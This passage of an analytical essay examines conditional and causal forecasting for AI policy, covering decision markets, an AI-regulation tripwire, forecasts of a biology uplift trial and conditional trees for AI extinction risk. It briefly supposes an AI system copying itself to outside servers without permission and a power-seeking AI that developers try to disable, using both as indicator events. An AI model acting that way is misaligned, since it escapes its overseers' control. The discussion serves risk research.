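Chen and colleagues found a remedy. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides each forecaster's score by the probability of the option that was actually chosen. Suppose the manager hires B 95% of the time and A 5% of the time. Scores for A are multiplied by 20 and scores for B by about 1.05. The expert's expected reward for correcting A's forecast is:

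0.05 × (1/0.05) × 0.01 = 0.01

The probabilities cancel out, so her expected reward is the same however likely the manager is to hire A. If she now lies about B by lowering its forecast from 80% to 65%, her expected score falls by (0.80 − 0.65)², or 0.0225.

Choosing the policy at random also avoids confounding. If a coin flip decides whether there is a pause, a pause is no longer evidence of a shock. Traders who expect their bets to count only if a coin flip makes the decision should therefore set prices that reflect the pause's causal effect.

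The remedy also works with ordinary trading. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), a contract on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen pays $20 instead of $1.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the remedy works only if every option has some chance of being chosen, so the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks bad. In the constructed case, a 5% chance of making the wrong decision about the pause would add only about 0.12 percentage points to the risk of harm. But suppose officials are deciding whether to release a model, and the forecasts give a 30% chance of catastrophe if they release it and 5% if they don't. A 5% chance of releasing it anyway would add 1.25 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which is far too much to accept for better forecasts.

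Making the bad option less likely makes the payouts larger. If the organiser could owe traders up to $10,000 on an option before any weighting, it could owe up to $200,000 when that option has a 5% chance and $10 million when it has a 0.1% chance. With a budget of $1 million, it couldn't give the option less than a 1% chance.

Traders might also doubt that officials would keep their promise to follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues say that for a manager to deliberately risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect officials to ignore the draw whenever it selects a dangerous option, they can again make any forecast about that option without risking money. The proof also assumes that forecasters have no outside stake in the decision. An AI company that would lose $100 million from a licensing law might be willing to lose $1 million in the market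 to stop it.

Dynomight suggests a version that randomizes only one in 20 decisions. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker can use the prices. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip settles the decision. Chance therefore picks the worse of two options only once in 40 decisions on average. But, as with any condition that rarely holds, traders have less reason to research carefully unless the payouts are much larger.

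Randomising is easier to accept when a bad choice does little damage. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to estimate which findings in about 3,000 social science publications would hold up if someone repeated the study. Other researchers would repeat only about 250 of the studies. The team planned to use decision markets to help choose some of them, and an unlucky draw would at worst waste some research money. An AI regulator could choose which companies to audit in a similar way, but it couldn't reasonably use this method to decide whether to allow a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

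Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, try to avoid random choices altogether. The decision-maker has private evidence about the options and pays forecasters for predicting it. She can then score every forecaster before she decides and is free to choose the best option. For example, a regulator could commission a secret review of a proposed licensing rule and pay forecasters for predicting its findings.

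However, the design assumes that the decision-maker's evidence is independent of the forecasters' evidence, given the true quality of the options. If the secret reviewers and the forecasters have read the same flawed study, the forecasters will earn money by repeating its mistake. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the design only in simulations.

### Fixes that don't need dice

The simplest fix is to specify how the condition comes about. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* does this when forecasting the date a US restriction on an AI model would end. One forecast assumes that officials had made an honest mistake, and another assumes a real risk of foreign access. For the pause, the question could ask about the chance of harm if Congress adds a pause to a spending bill without any AI accident beforehand. In the constructed case, the forecasts would be 4% with a pause and 6% without one,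 correctly showing that a pause lowers the chance of harm. But a pause without a prior accident happens in only 49 of the 10,000 worlds, so the forecast would almost always be void.

A more complete fix is to condition on the confounder. Forecasters estimate the harm with and without a pause, both after a shock and without one, then average across the shock and no-shock cases, weighting by the overall chance of a shock. This method gave the causal forecasts of 5.1% and 7.5% in the constructed case. It also works for the North Korea example. Whoever wins, the chance of an attack is 1/2 if Kim stays in power and 0 if he doesn't, and the chance that he stays is 4/7, so both causal forecasts are 2/7.

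But the forecasters have to know what the confounders are and measure them well. If the question's definition of a shock is too narrow and misses half of all shocks at random, the adjusted forecasts in the constructed case become 33% with a pause and 7.1% without one. The pause still looks more than four times as dangerous as doing nothing.

Anders_H points out that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders. Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 combinations, each of which needs one market with the policy and one without it. Nearly all of these 2,048 markets would end up void. Forecasters must also avoid adjusting for anything the policy changes. If a pause works by slowing AI companies, then comparing worlds in which they move at the same speed would hide its benefit.

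Dynomight reports that Hanson has also suggested markets that count only if a vote is very close. If a pause passes or fails by one vote, luck probably made the difference, so the worlds with and without a pause should otherwise be similar. But the result may not apply to worlds where the vote is less close. Suppose there has been a shock in 60% of the worlds with a close vote. The risk of harm in those worlds is 38% with a pause and 50% without one. The pause correctly looks helpful, but the reduction in risk is more than five times its effect across all worlds.

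The closeness of a result can also have effects. A losing presidential candidate might accept a clear defeat but dispute a narrow one. Similarly, a pause that passed by one vote might be weaker, because companies would expect Congress to repeal it soon.

### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch's fix is a "decision forecast". The user lists the options, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000 to an organisation. The AI forecaster takes the role of an adviser who can influence the choice, and forecasts the outcome of each option as a separate hypothetical. It has to include other people's reactions, so any additional donors a public donation would attract count as part of its effect.

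FutureSearch says this works when four conditions hold:

- One specific person makes the decision. With a committee, the forecaster starts to think about what would make its members agree.
- The decision-maker shares the relevant context, so the forecaster has something to work with and the choice is less likely to reveal a hidden fact.
- The decision is soon, which leaves little time for news that could affect both the choice and the outcome.
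- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise the forecaster has to consider that a "no" this month may become a "yes" next month.

These conditions are sensible, and each addresses a recognisable cause of error. Grants usually meet them. An AI company's decision to publish a model's weights may come close to meeting them if its chief executive has the final say, because nobody can recall the files once people have downloaded them. The US government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 would fail the fourth condition, since officials withdrew it after 18 days. A legislative pause fails the first and fourth, and FutureSearch admits it hasn't fixed its opening example.

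There is little evidence that the method works. FutureSearch, which sells the product, says that its approach comes from practice, not theory. It bases its claim that the forecasts reflect causes on reading the AI's reasoning, and it cites the track record of the underlying forecaster. That record might show that the forecaster predicts events well, but even an excellent predictor can be poor at estimating effects. The 62% forecast, for example, was well reasoned. A better test would compare decision forecasts with the results of randomised trials.

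### Can anyone score an "all else equal" forecast?

Some forecasters would object to making causal forecasts at all. Such a forecast compares what would happen with a pause and without one, given the same history up to the decision. Only one of the two can happen, so the forecast for the other can never be scored.

Adding "all else equal" to the question doesn't solve this, and a forecaster who follows that instruction may score worse than one who ignores it. Suppose one forecaster reports the causal probability of harm under a pause, 5.1%, and another ignores the instruction and reports 42%. If organisers score them whenever a pause happens, most of those pauses will have followed a shock, and harm will occur in 42% of the scored cases. The first forecaster's average Brier score will be worse by (0.42 − 0.051)², or about 0.14. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best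 by reporting their honest beliefs about what will happen in the cases that are scored, and here those cases mostly involve a shock.

I think this is a good reason to avoid rewarding causal forecasts like ordinary ones, but not to stop asking for them.

Organisers can still score many of the inputs. In the constructed case, they can check the 2% chance of a shock against a set of similar questions. They can also test the 6% chance of harm without a shock or a pause, because those conditions hold in almost every world. The forecasts with a pause are much harder to test because pauses are rare. The evidence will therefore be weakest for the effect of the policy, and a legislator should ask for the reasoning behind that estimate. Even an untested estimate of that effect would be more useful to her than a well-tested 42%.

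### A tripwire based on conditional forecasts

These distinctions matter for a recent proposal to regulate AI. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) suggests giving AI forecasting systems, called evaluators, read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would forecast the probability of specific disasters if a lab deploys its next model, over periods of one to twelve months. A high probability would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause on further development. The pause would end once the forecast probability of disaster if development resumed had fallen for a fixed period.

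Abaluck wants regulators to act before a dangerous capability shows up in tests. He acknowledges that forecasts of each regulation's effects are in principle more relevant to decisions. But he argues that those forecasts depend heavily on the regulation's details, while a forecast conditional on deployment can at least show that some action is needed.

A conditional forecast can reasonably serve as an alarm, because an alarm doesn't have to identify the best response. If the forecast risk is 10%, regulators have good reason to investigate, but they still don't know whether a pause would lower the risk or just let a less careful rival get ahead.

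Abaluck also words his questions carefully. In one example, OpenAI deploys a future GPT-7 with general access before June 2028 and without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029. For the incident to count, access to GPT-7 must have been a necessary or substantial contributing factor. This requirement excludes attacks unrelated to the model, so a single forecast comes much closer to measuring the harm GPT-7 does. But it doesn't subtract attacks that GPT-7 helps to prevent, and it may include some that would have happened anyway with a rival's model.

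The clause also does not change the condition. If OpenAI would skip the safeguards only after tests had shown that GPT-7 was harmless, the forecast conditional on deployment will be lower than the risk of deploying it now. This is the same error as in the example of the model released in June. If OpenAI would skip them only because it had become reckless, the forecast could be too high.

The evaluators' access to the lab should reduce both errors. If they can see everything that OpenAI's managers can see, they learn little from the decision to deploy. Hanson's suggestion of letting insiders trade relies on the same idea. But today's research notes don't contain the results of next month's tests, so forecasts for later deployments are the most vulnerable to these errors.

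The tripwire creates another problem, because the forecasts influence the condition. An evaluator that knows regulators will block any dangerous deployment may reason that if the deployment goes ahead, the regulators must have found it safe. It could then report a low risk for a model that would be very dangerous without their intervention. High forecasts would also be hard to check, because they would usually stop the deployment and void the question.

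The rule for ending a pause is even more vulnerable to this mistake. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if work on it resumes today, and regulators will allow work to resume only after engineers have cut the risk to 1%. On the first day of the pause, the correct forecast of disaster given that work later resumes is already 1%, because work will resume only if the engineers succeed. If regulators ended the pause on the basis of that forecast, they would do so before anyone had fixed the model. They should ask for the risk if work resumed today with the current safeguards, whatever the tests or other forecasts showed. That risk would stay at 10% until the engineers had made progress.

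## How well do forecasters estimate causal effects?

A causal forecast predicts what will happen with and without an intervention. A randomised experiment can test both predictions, while a decision that Congress makes once can test only one. Researchers randomly choose which people receive a treatment, then estimate its effect from the difference between the treated and untreated groups. If someone has forecast both groups' results in advance, researchers can score her estimate of the effect.

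Few experiments bear directly on AI policy. The best example with accompanying forecasts is a trial that tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse to build a virus.

### Forecasting the Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 laboratory novices eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use several leading language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the model group.

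Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. The table uses the medians that Parry, Williams and colleagues give in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*:

| | Internet only | With language models | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
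| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. (The last two columns compare one median with another, which may differ from the median forecaster's estimate of the effect.)

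The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Superforecasters came closest on the success rates both with and without language models. However, much of the virologists' error came from misjudging how hard the tasks are for a beginner rather than what language models add. The superforecasters' medians implied a gain of 8 percentage points and the virologists' a gain of 10, so the two groups gave similar estimates of the models' effect. Measured as a ratio, the virologists' expected effect was closer to the result.

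The differences between the groups are also statistically weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got p-values of 0.065 for the model group and 0.179 for the internet group. When they compared superforecasters with all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727 respectively. None of these is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they resampled their respondents, superforecasters gave the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples, so the order is probably right for this trial. But everyone forecast the same trial, and people who tend to give low numbers will look skilful whenever the answer is low.

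The trial's estimate is imprecise because only nine people finished the core tasks. Its 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. A rough calculation from the same counts puts the difference between −9 and +6 percentage points, which excludes their 15. The result is strong evidence against a large increase in the number of successful novices, but it does not rule out that models doubled a very low success rate. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

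### What the forecasters did with the result

The same people had also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues' summary says that most forecasters revised this risk down slightly, but by their own count 26 lowered it, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The 15 people who had been most accurate about the trial responded similarly. Six lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised theirs, and the group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

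Such a small update seems reasonable because the trial tested models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028. The definition of an outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which don't require a novice or a language model.

The forecasters changed their forecasts of the trial itself much more. Before the results, their median success rate for the model group was 27% with mid-2025 models. Afterward, their median for a repeat in 2026 with newer models was 7%, and half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. Their median for a repeat in 2030 was 11%. This is a large revision to base on four successful participants.

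### Sign, ranking and size

Social scientists have collected forecasts of many experiments, which can show whether people generally misjudge effects in a way that one trial can't. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 different payments and psychological nudges would change people's effort on a task. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's field, rank and citations were unrelated to accuracy. As a group, the experts were more accurate than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments by effect.

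A much larger collection comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers gather forecasts of their results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of them. The average forecast predicted well which effects were large, but forecasters overestimated effects on average, as forecasters also did for the Active Site trial. Expertise in the relevant field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some forecasters did consistently well across studies, which makes it more plausible that the superforecasters' lead on the Active Site trial came from skill.

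*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) examined five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted experimental results. It found that the scientists did no better, and often did worse, than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect".

The two findings can both be true. Suppose three training programmes cut safety incidents by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a forecaster predicts cuts of 3, 5 and 7. She gets every sign and the order right, but her average error is 3 points. Predicting no effect each time would give an average error of 2 points. If she had halved her forecasts, her average error would have been half a point.

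A legislator could have relied on the forecaster's ranking to choose between programmes, but would have been badly misled about whether the best one was worth its cost, because the forecaster overestimated the effects. Forecasters can correct for this by moving estimated effects toward zero, as they would move a guess toward the average of a reference class, but they need a record of past trials to know how far.

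*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* describes forecasts of a trial that found no effect. The forecasters were far too optimistic, and telling them about a pilot made no difference. Self-described experts in the area were especially reluctant to accept new information that the treatment didn't work.

Predicting the sign of an effect correctly is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because researchers mostly test things they expect to help and harmful effects are fairly uncommon, so "it helps a bit" is a safe guess. In AI policy, people often disagree about the sign itself, as with a pause in AI development. A forecaster with a good record on job-training programmes may have had very little practice at that kind of question.

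### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Language models can also forecast experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, matching them at least as well as human forecasts did. However, correlation doesn't show whether forecasts are the right size, because doubling every forecast would leave it unchanged. GPT-4 overestimated the effects, as people do.

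The newest test also measures how well models predict the size of effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the public plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results without web access. She tested each model only on papers released after its cutoff date, to keep the answers out of its training data. Her full sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the latest cutoff, so she could test it on only 862 effects from 21 papers.

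Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. If test scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 10 points. These are the average squared errors on the 21 papers, with each paper counting equally:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
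| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's squared error was 47% lower than that of the "no effect" rule that had beaten Bowen's behavioural scientists. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the result. Some of the remaining error comes from the studies themselves, because a study with few participants can miss the true effect. For the studies where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error fell to 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for "no effect".

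The forecast differences between effects were also about the right size, though slightly exaggerated. When Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 SD larger than another, the real gap averaged about 0.086 SD. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83%. Results were harder to predict where the ranges were wider, so the width of a range could give an official some warning of which estimates not to trust.

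Vivalt's results are good evidence that forecasting causal effects is possible, but they come from favourable conditions. She began with 14,103 questions and could match only about a tenth closely enough to a published result. Studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast. No human forecasters predicted the same effects, so nobody knows how experts would have done. Some results might have leaked into the models' training data. Vivalt tested for this by removing up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

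### Rerunning history in a simulation

Experiments measure the effects of treatments that researchers can assign, but many governance questions are about a single past or future decision, such as what would have happened if the US government had left Fable 5 alone in June 2026. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied such questions in a programme called FOCUS. The programme aimed to help analysts learn better lessons from failures, which depends on knowing what a different choice would have led to. To test its methods, hundreds of people forecast alternative outcomes in complex simulations, where the organisers could change a decision and see what followed.

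*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one team's method, in which groups of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about a simulated game. They studied the background, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, then discussed their disagreements and revised it. Combining each person's first and final forecasts worked slightly better than combining only the final ones. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what actually happened in the game made the combined answer slightly worse. Both differences are tiny, but the second is weak evidence that knowing the facts of a case and judging how the alternatives would have turned out are separate skills.

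Neither IARPA's summary nor the poster by Widmer and colleagues reports the forecasts' overall accuracy. FOCUS is therefore better evidence that organisers can test counterfactual forecasts than that forecasters make them accurately.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) have since built a similar test for language models from Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. They copy a saved game, change one thing, and play on, so they can score a forecast of P(Y|do X) directly. In one pilot they turned a civilisation into a republic, and in the other they gave it 500 gold. Knowing about the change made the forecasts of all nine models in the main comparison slightly more accurate.

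In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Its forecasts seem to have responded to the change without correctly predicting its effect. Lee and colleagues call these runs demonstrations. The computer players also follow fixed rules, unlike a government or an AI company that adapts to what its rivals do.

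### Effects that nobody has measured

The biggest questions in AI policy have no trials or realistic simulations, so the only estimates come from asking panels for probabilities under different conditions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

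The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, so that increase of 1.2 points isn't the effect of passing the test. The score matters as a sign of what AI can do more generally. If a company secretly trained a model on the answers, the model would pass and the risk of an epidemic would hardly change.

The researchers found that AI had already met the condition when OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists in April 2025, though most participants had expected this after 2030. Experts who stood by their conditional forecasts should then have raised their estimates well above 0.3%, but the median for a similar outbreak in the later Active Site survey was still 0.3%. The two panels weren't identical, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that people may overstate how much a development would change their minds.

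The estimates for safeguards come closer to a causal effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median risk of 1.25% when experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The risk fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that frontier models had to keep their weights closed and have protections against jailbreaks, and that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline.

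The AI capability is the same in both scenarios, so it can't explain the difference. But the safeguards might still be evidence of other differences between the scenarios. The 0.4% figure would understate how much the measures help if the experts imagined that governments had acted after a frightening attack, and overstate it if they imagined unusually competent governments. The figure is also for the whole package, so a legislator who can only pass the screening law can't tell from it how much of the benefit she would get.

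The widest gap between conditional forecasts is in LEAP's ninth survey, where the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under slow progress and a 10% chance under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that such scenarios "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress.

Some of the gap probably is causal. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The survey also allows a rough check on whether the rapid world is just more dangerous in general. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of about 7%, and again about 5% for other causes. If experts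 had mainly treated rapid progress as a sign of a reckless or unstable world, the 5% should have been higher in that scenario. (These are medians of different answers, so the subtraction is only approximate.)

The harder problem is that nobody can enact "slow progress". The scenario doesn't specify whether AI slowed because of a law, a war that cut off the supply of chips, or a technical dead end, and the risks differ depending on the cause. Even if the whole 8-point gap in risk between the scenarios were causal, a law would probably only change the odds of each scenario. If it lowered the chance of rapid progress from 40% to 30%, the risk of catastrophe would fall by only 0.8 points, from 5.2% to 4.4%.

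### From a trial to a national law

A good record of forecasting trial results is some reason to trust a person's forecast of what an AI law would do, but a much weaker one than it looks, largely because a trial leaves most of the world as it was. Suppose researchers get 50 of a country's 500 sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers, and suspicious orders to those 50 fall by 90%. Most of those buyers may have switched to the other 450 sellers. A law would cover all 500, so buyers would have to find a supplier abroad or make the DNA themselves. A forecaster mainly needs to know how many would do that, and the trial provides almost no evidence on it.

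Effects also vary from place to place. For comparison with her AI forecasts, Vivalt took older evaluations of development programmes and predicted each study's result from other studies of the same kind of programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD, and the average was 0.170 SD because some predictions were far off. Some results do hold in new settings. In work described in Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, DellaVigna and Pope changed the participants in a button-pushing experiment, and then the task, and got similar results each time. But pressing buttons is very simple behaviour, and an AI company with lawyers and lobbyists has many more ways to respond to a rule.

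Forecasters also know less in advance about how a law will be written and enforced than about how a trial will be run. Researchers mostly follow their written plans, and Vivalt's models tended to be more accurate when those plans were longer. But Congress may rewrite a bill the night before a vote, and an agency may barely enforce the resulting law.

Forecasts of a national law's effect are also hard to check because there is only one country to observe. Suppose a law prevents 20 out of 100 serious AI incidents a year, but the yearly count has a standard deviation of 30 for unrelated reasons. There would still be about a one-in-three chance of more incidents in the first year of the law than in the year before. A forecaster who predicted that the law would backfire could then appear more accurate than one who had estimated its effect perfectly. A trial avoids most of this problem by using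 a comparison group and many participants.

It is hard to forecast how an outcome would change without an intervention. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* covers two tournaments in which social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or members of the public, although social scientists with expertise in the subject did better.

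The Active Site forecasters expected only part of any effect in the laboratory to carry over to the outside world. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold effect on novices therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. With 50% of novices succeeding, the median was 1.3%. A new trial could check the forecasts of how much a model helps novices, but nobody has a way to check the forecasts of how that help changes the risk of an outbreak.

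Comparisons between states or countries can partly substitute for randomised trials. Two of the 39 papers Vivalt initially collected study policies that no researcher randomised: bans on phones in schools, and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Both papers compare how outcomes changed in places with and without the policy. Forecasters could build a track record on AI laws in the same way if some US states passed them and others didn't. This would work best for rules on local uses, such as AI in schools or hiring. It would work much less well for rules on frontier models, because a company that changes its model to satisfy one large state will probably release the same model everywhere, so states without the law will get its effects too.

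## Which early events would most change a long-range forecast?

A government can watch for events in the next few years that would make an AI catastrophe by 2100 look more or less likely. These events only have to be evidence about the outcome, not causes of it, so correlations that can mislead a legislator choosing a policy are useful for forecasting. For example, a frightening AI accident is a good indicator even if it only reveals that the technology was already dangerous.

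### How to build a conditional tree

A conditional tree is a diagram that links early events to a later outcome and gives a probability for each branch. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this method to study the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

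The interviewer asks for the expert's current estimate of the risk. She then asks what could happen by 2030 that would raise it most, and accepts only events the expert gives at least a 10% chance. The expert lists several, picks the best one, and says what his estimate would be if it happened. They repeat this for 2050 and 2070, looking for stronger signs of danger each time.

Question writers next turn each event into a question with resolution criteria, which can change its meaning. One expert imagined AI systems excluding many people from an important part of life, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question lists five ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a democracy's national election. The question leaves out the inadequate response, which makes it easier to judge but probably a weaker sign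 of danger.

Finally, forecasters estimate the chance of the event and the chance of the outcome with and without it. The two outcome estimates, weighted by the chances that the event does and doesn't happen, must average to the starting estimate to pass the expected evidence check.

Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 10% chance. She then considers an event that she thinks is 50% likely, and puts the chance of the outcome at 20% if the event happens and 6% if it doesn't. Those two conditional forecasts average 13%, so at least one of her numbers has to change. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025) also describes a shift from 10% to 13%, and treats it as a sign that thinking about the event has clarified the forecaster's view. In that case, she should replace the 10% rather than adjust the conditional forecasts to match it.

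McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters only for the risk if an event happened, and calculated the risk if it didn't. Their survey flagged impossible answers, which were common at first. For example, a forecaster who puts the overall risk at 5% can't also give an event a 50% chance and the risk after it 15%, because those two answers alone imply an overall risk of at least 7.5%. The highest risk she could give after the event is 10%. A forecaster can't consistently put the risk after a likely event very high unless her overall estimate is already high.

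### Measuring the value of an indicator

The value of information is how much a forecaster expects to gain by learning whether an event happened. Suppose she gives an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to outside servers without permission. If this happens, her forecast will rise to 15%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 2.5%. One measure of the event's value is the average squared change in her forecast:

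0.2 × (0.15 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.05)² = 0.0025

This is also the expected improvement in her Brier score. Her expected score is now 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. After she learns whether the event happened, it will be 0.15 × 0.85 in a fifth of cases and 0.025 × 0.975 in the rest, which averages 0.0450.

A good indicator needs both a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect on the forecast:

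| Indicator | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dramatic but very unlikely | 0.1% | 90% | 4.9% | 0.0007 |
| AI system copies itself | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 0.0025 |
| Likely but only mildly worrying | 50% | 7% | 3% | 0.0004 |

McCaslin and colleagues found that experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, and thought that their interview technique may have encouraged this.

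Their own measure uses the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. If a forecast moves from q to p, the expected gain is:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the example, the KL divergence between the updated and original forecasts is 0.0703 if the AI copies itself, which has a 20% chance of happening, and 0.0080 if it doesn't. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0703 + 0.8 × 0.0080, or about 0.020. The maximum is the gain from learning the final outcome itself, −q ln(q) − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where q is the outcome's probability. When q is 5%, this is about 0.199, so the indicator provides about 10% of the maximum. The same calculation with the Brier score gives 0.0025/0.0475, or about 5%.

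Neither measure accounts for how people would act on the information. If a government would start an emergency programme once the risk reached 10%, the AI copying itself could trigger the programme. The likely event in the table would leave the risk between 3% and 7%, too low to trigger it.

### Which events ranked highest?

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers chose a shortlist using these answers, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts, most of them very concerned about AI, each answered a random subset. On average, the superforecasters estimated the extinction risk at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

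The table shows how much some of the questions were worth to each group, as an average percentage of the maximum:

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds poorly | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, the internet, their money, or some housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
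| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, controlling AI is hard, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

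Superforecasters seemed to put more weight on visible harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had learned to control advanced AI. The last event raised the experts' average estimate by half but lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters thought a world without aligned advanced AI would probably have no advanced AI at all.

For the experts, the most informative events came too late to be much use as warnings. Their questions for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum value, compared with 0.63% for 2030. A government that needs to act before 2030 would learn fairly little from watching any one of the events in the 2030 questions.

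The exact ranking isn't very reliable, because in each group no difference between two questions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 3.6% for people being shut out of ordinary life came mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Under the Brier score, the same answer would have scored only about 5% of the maximum.

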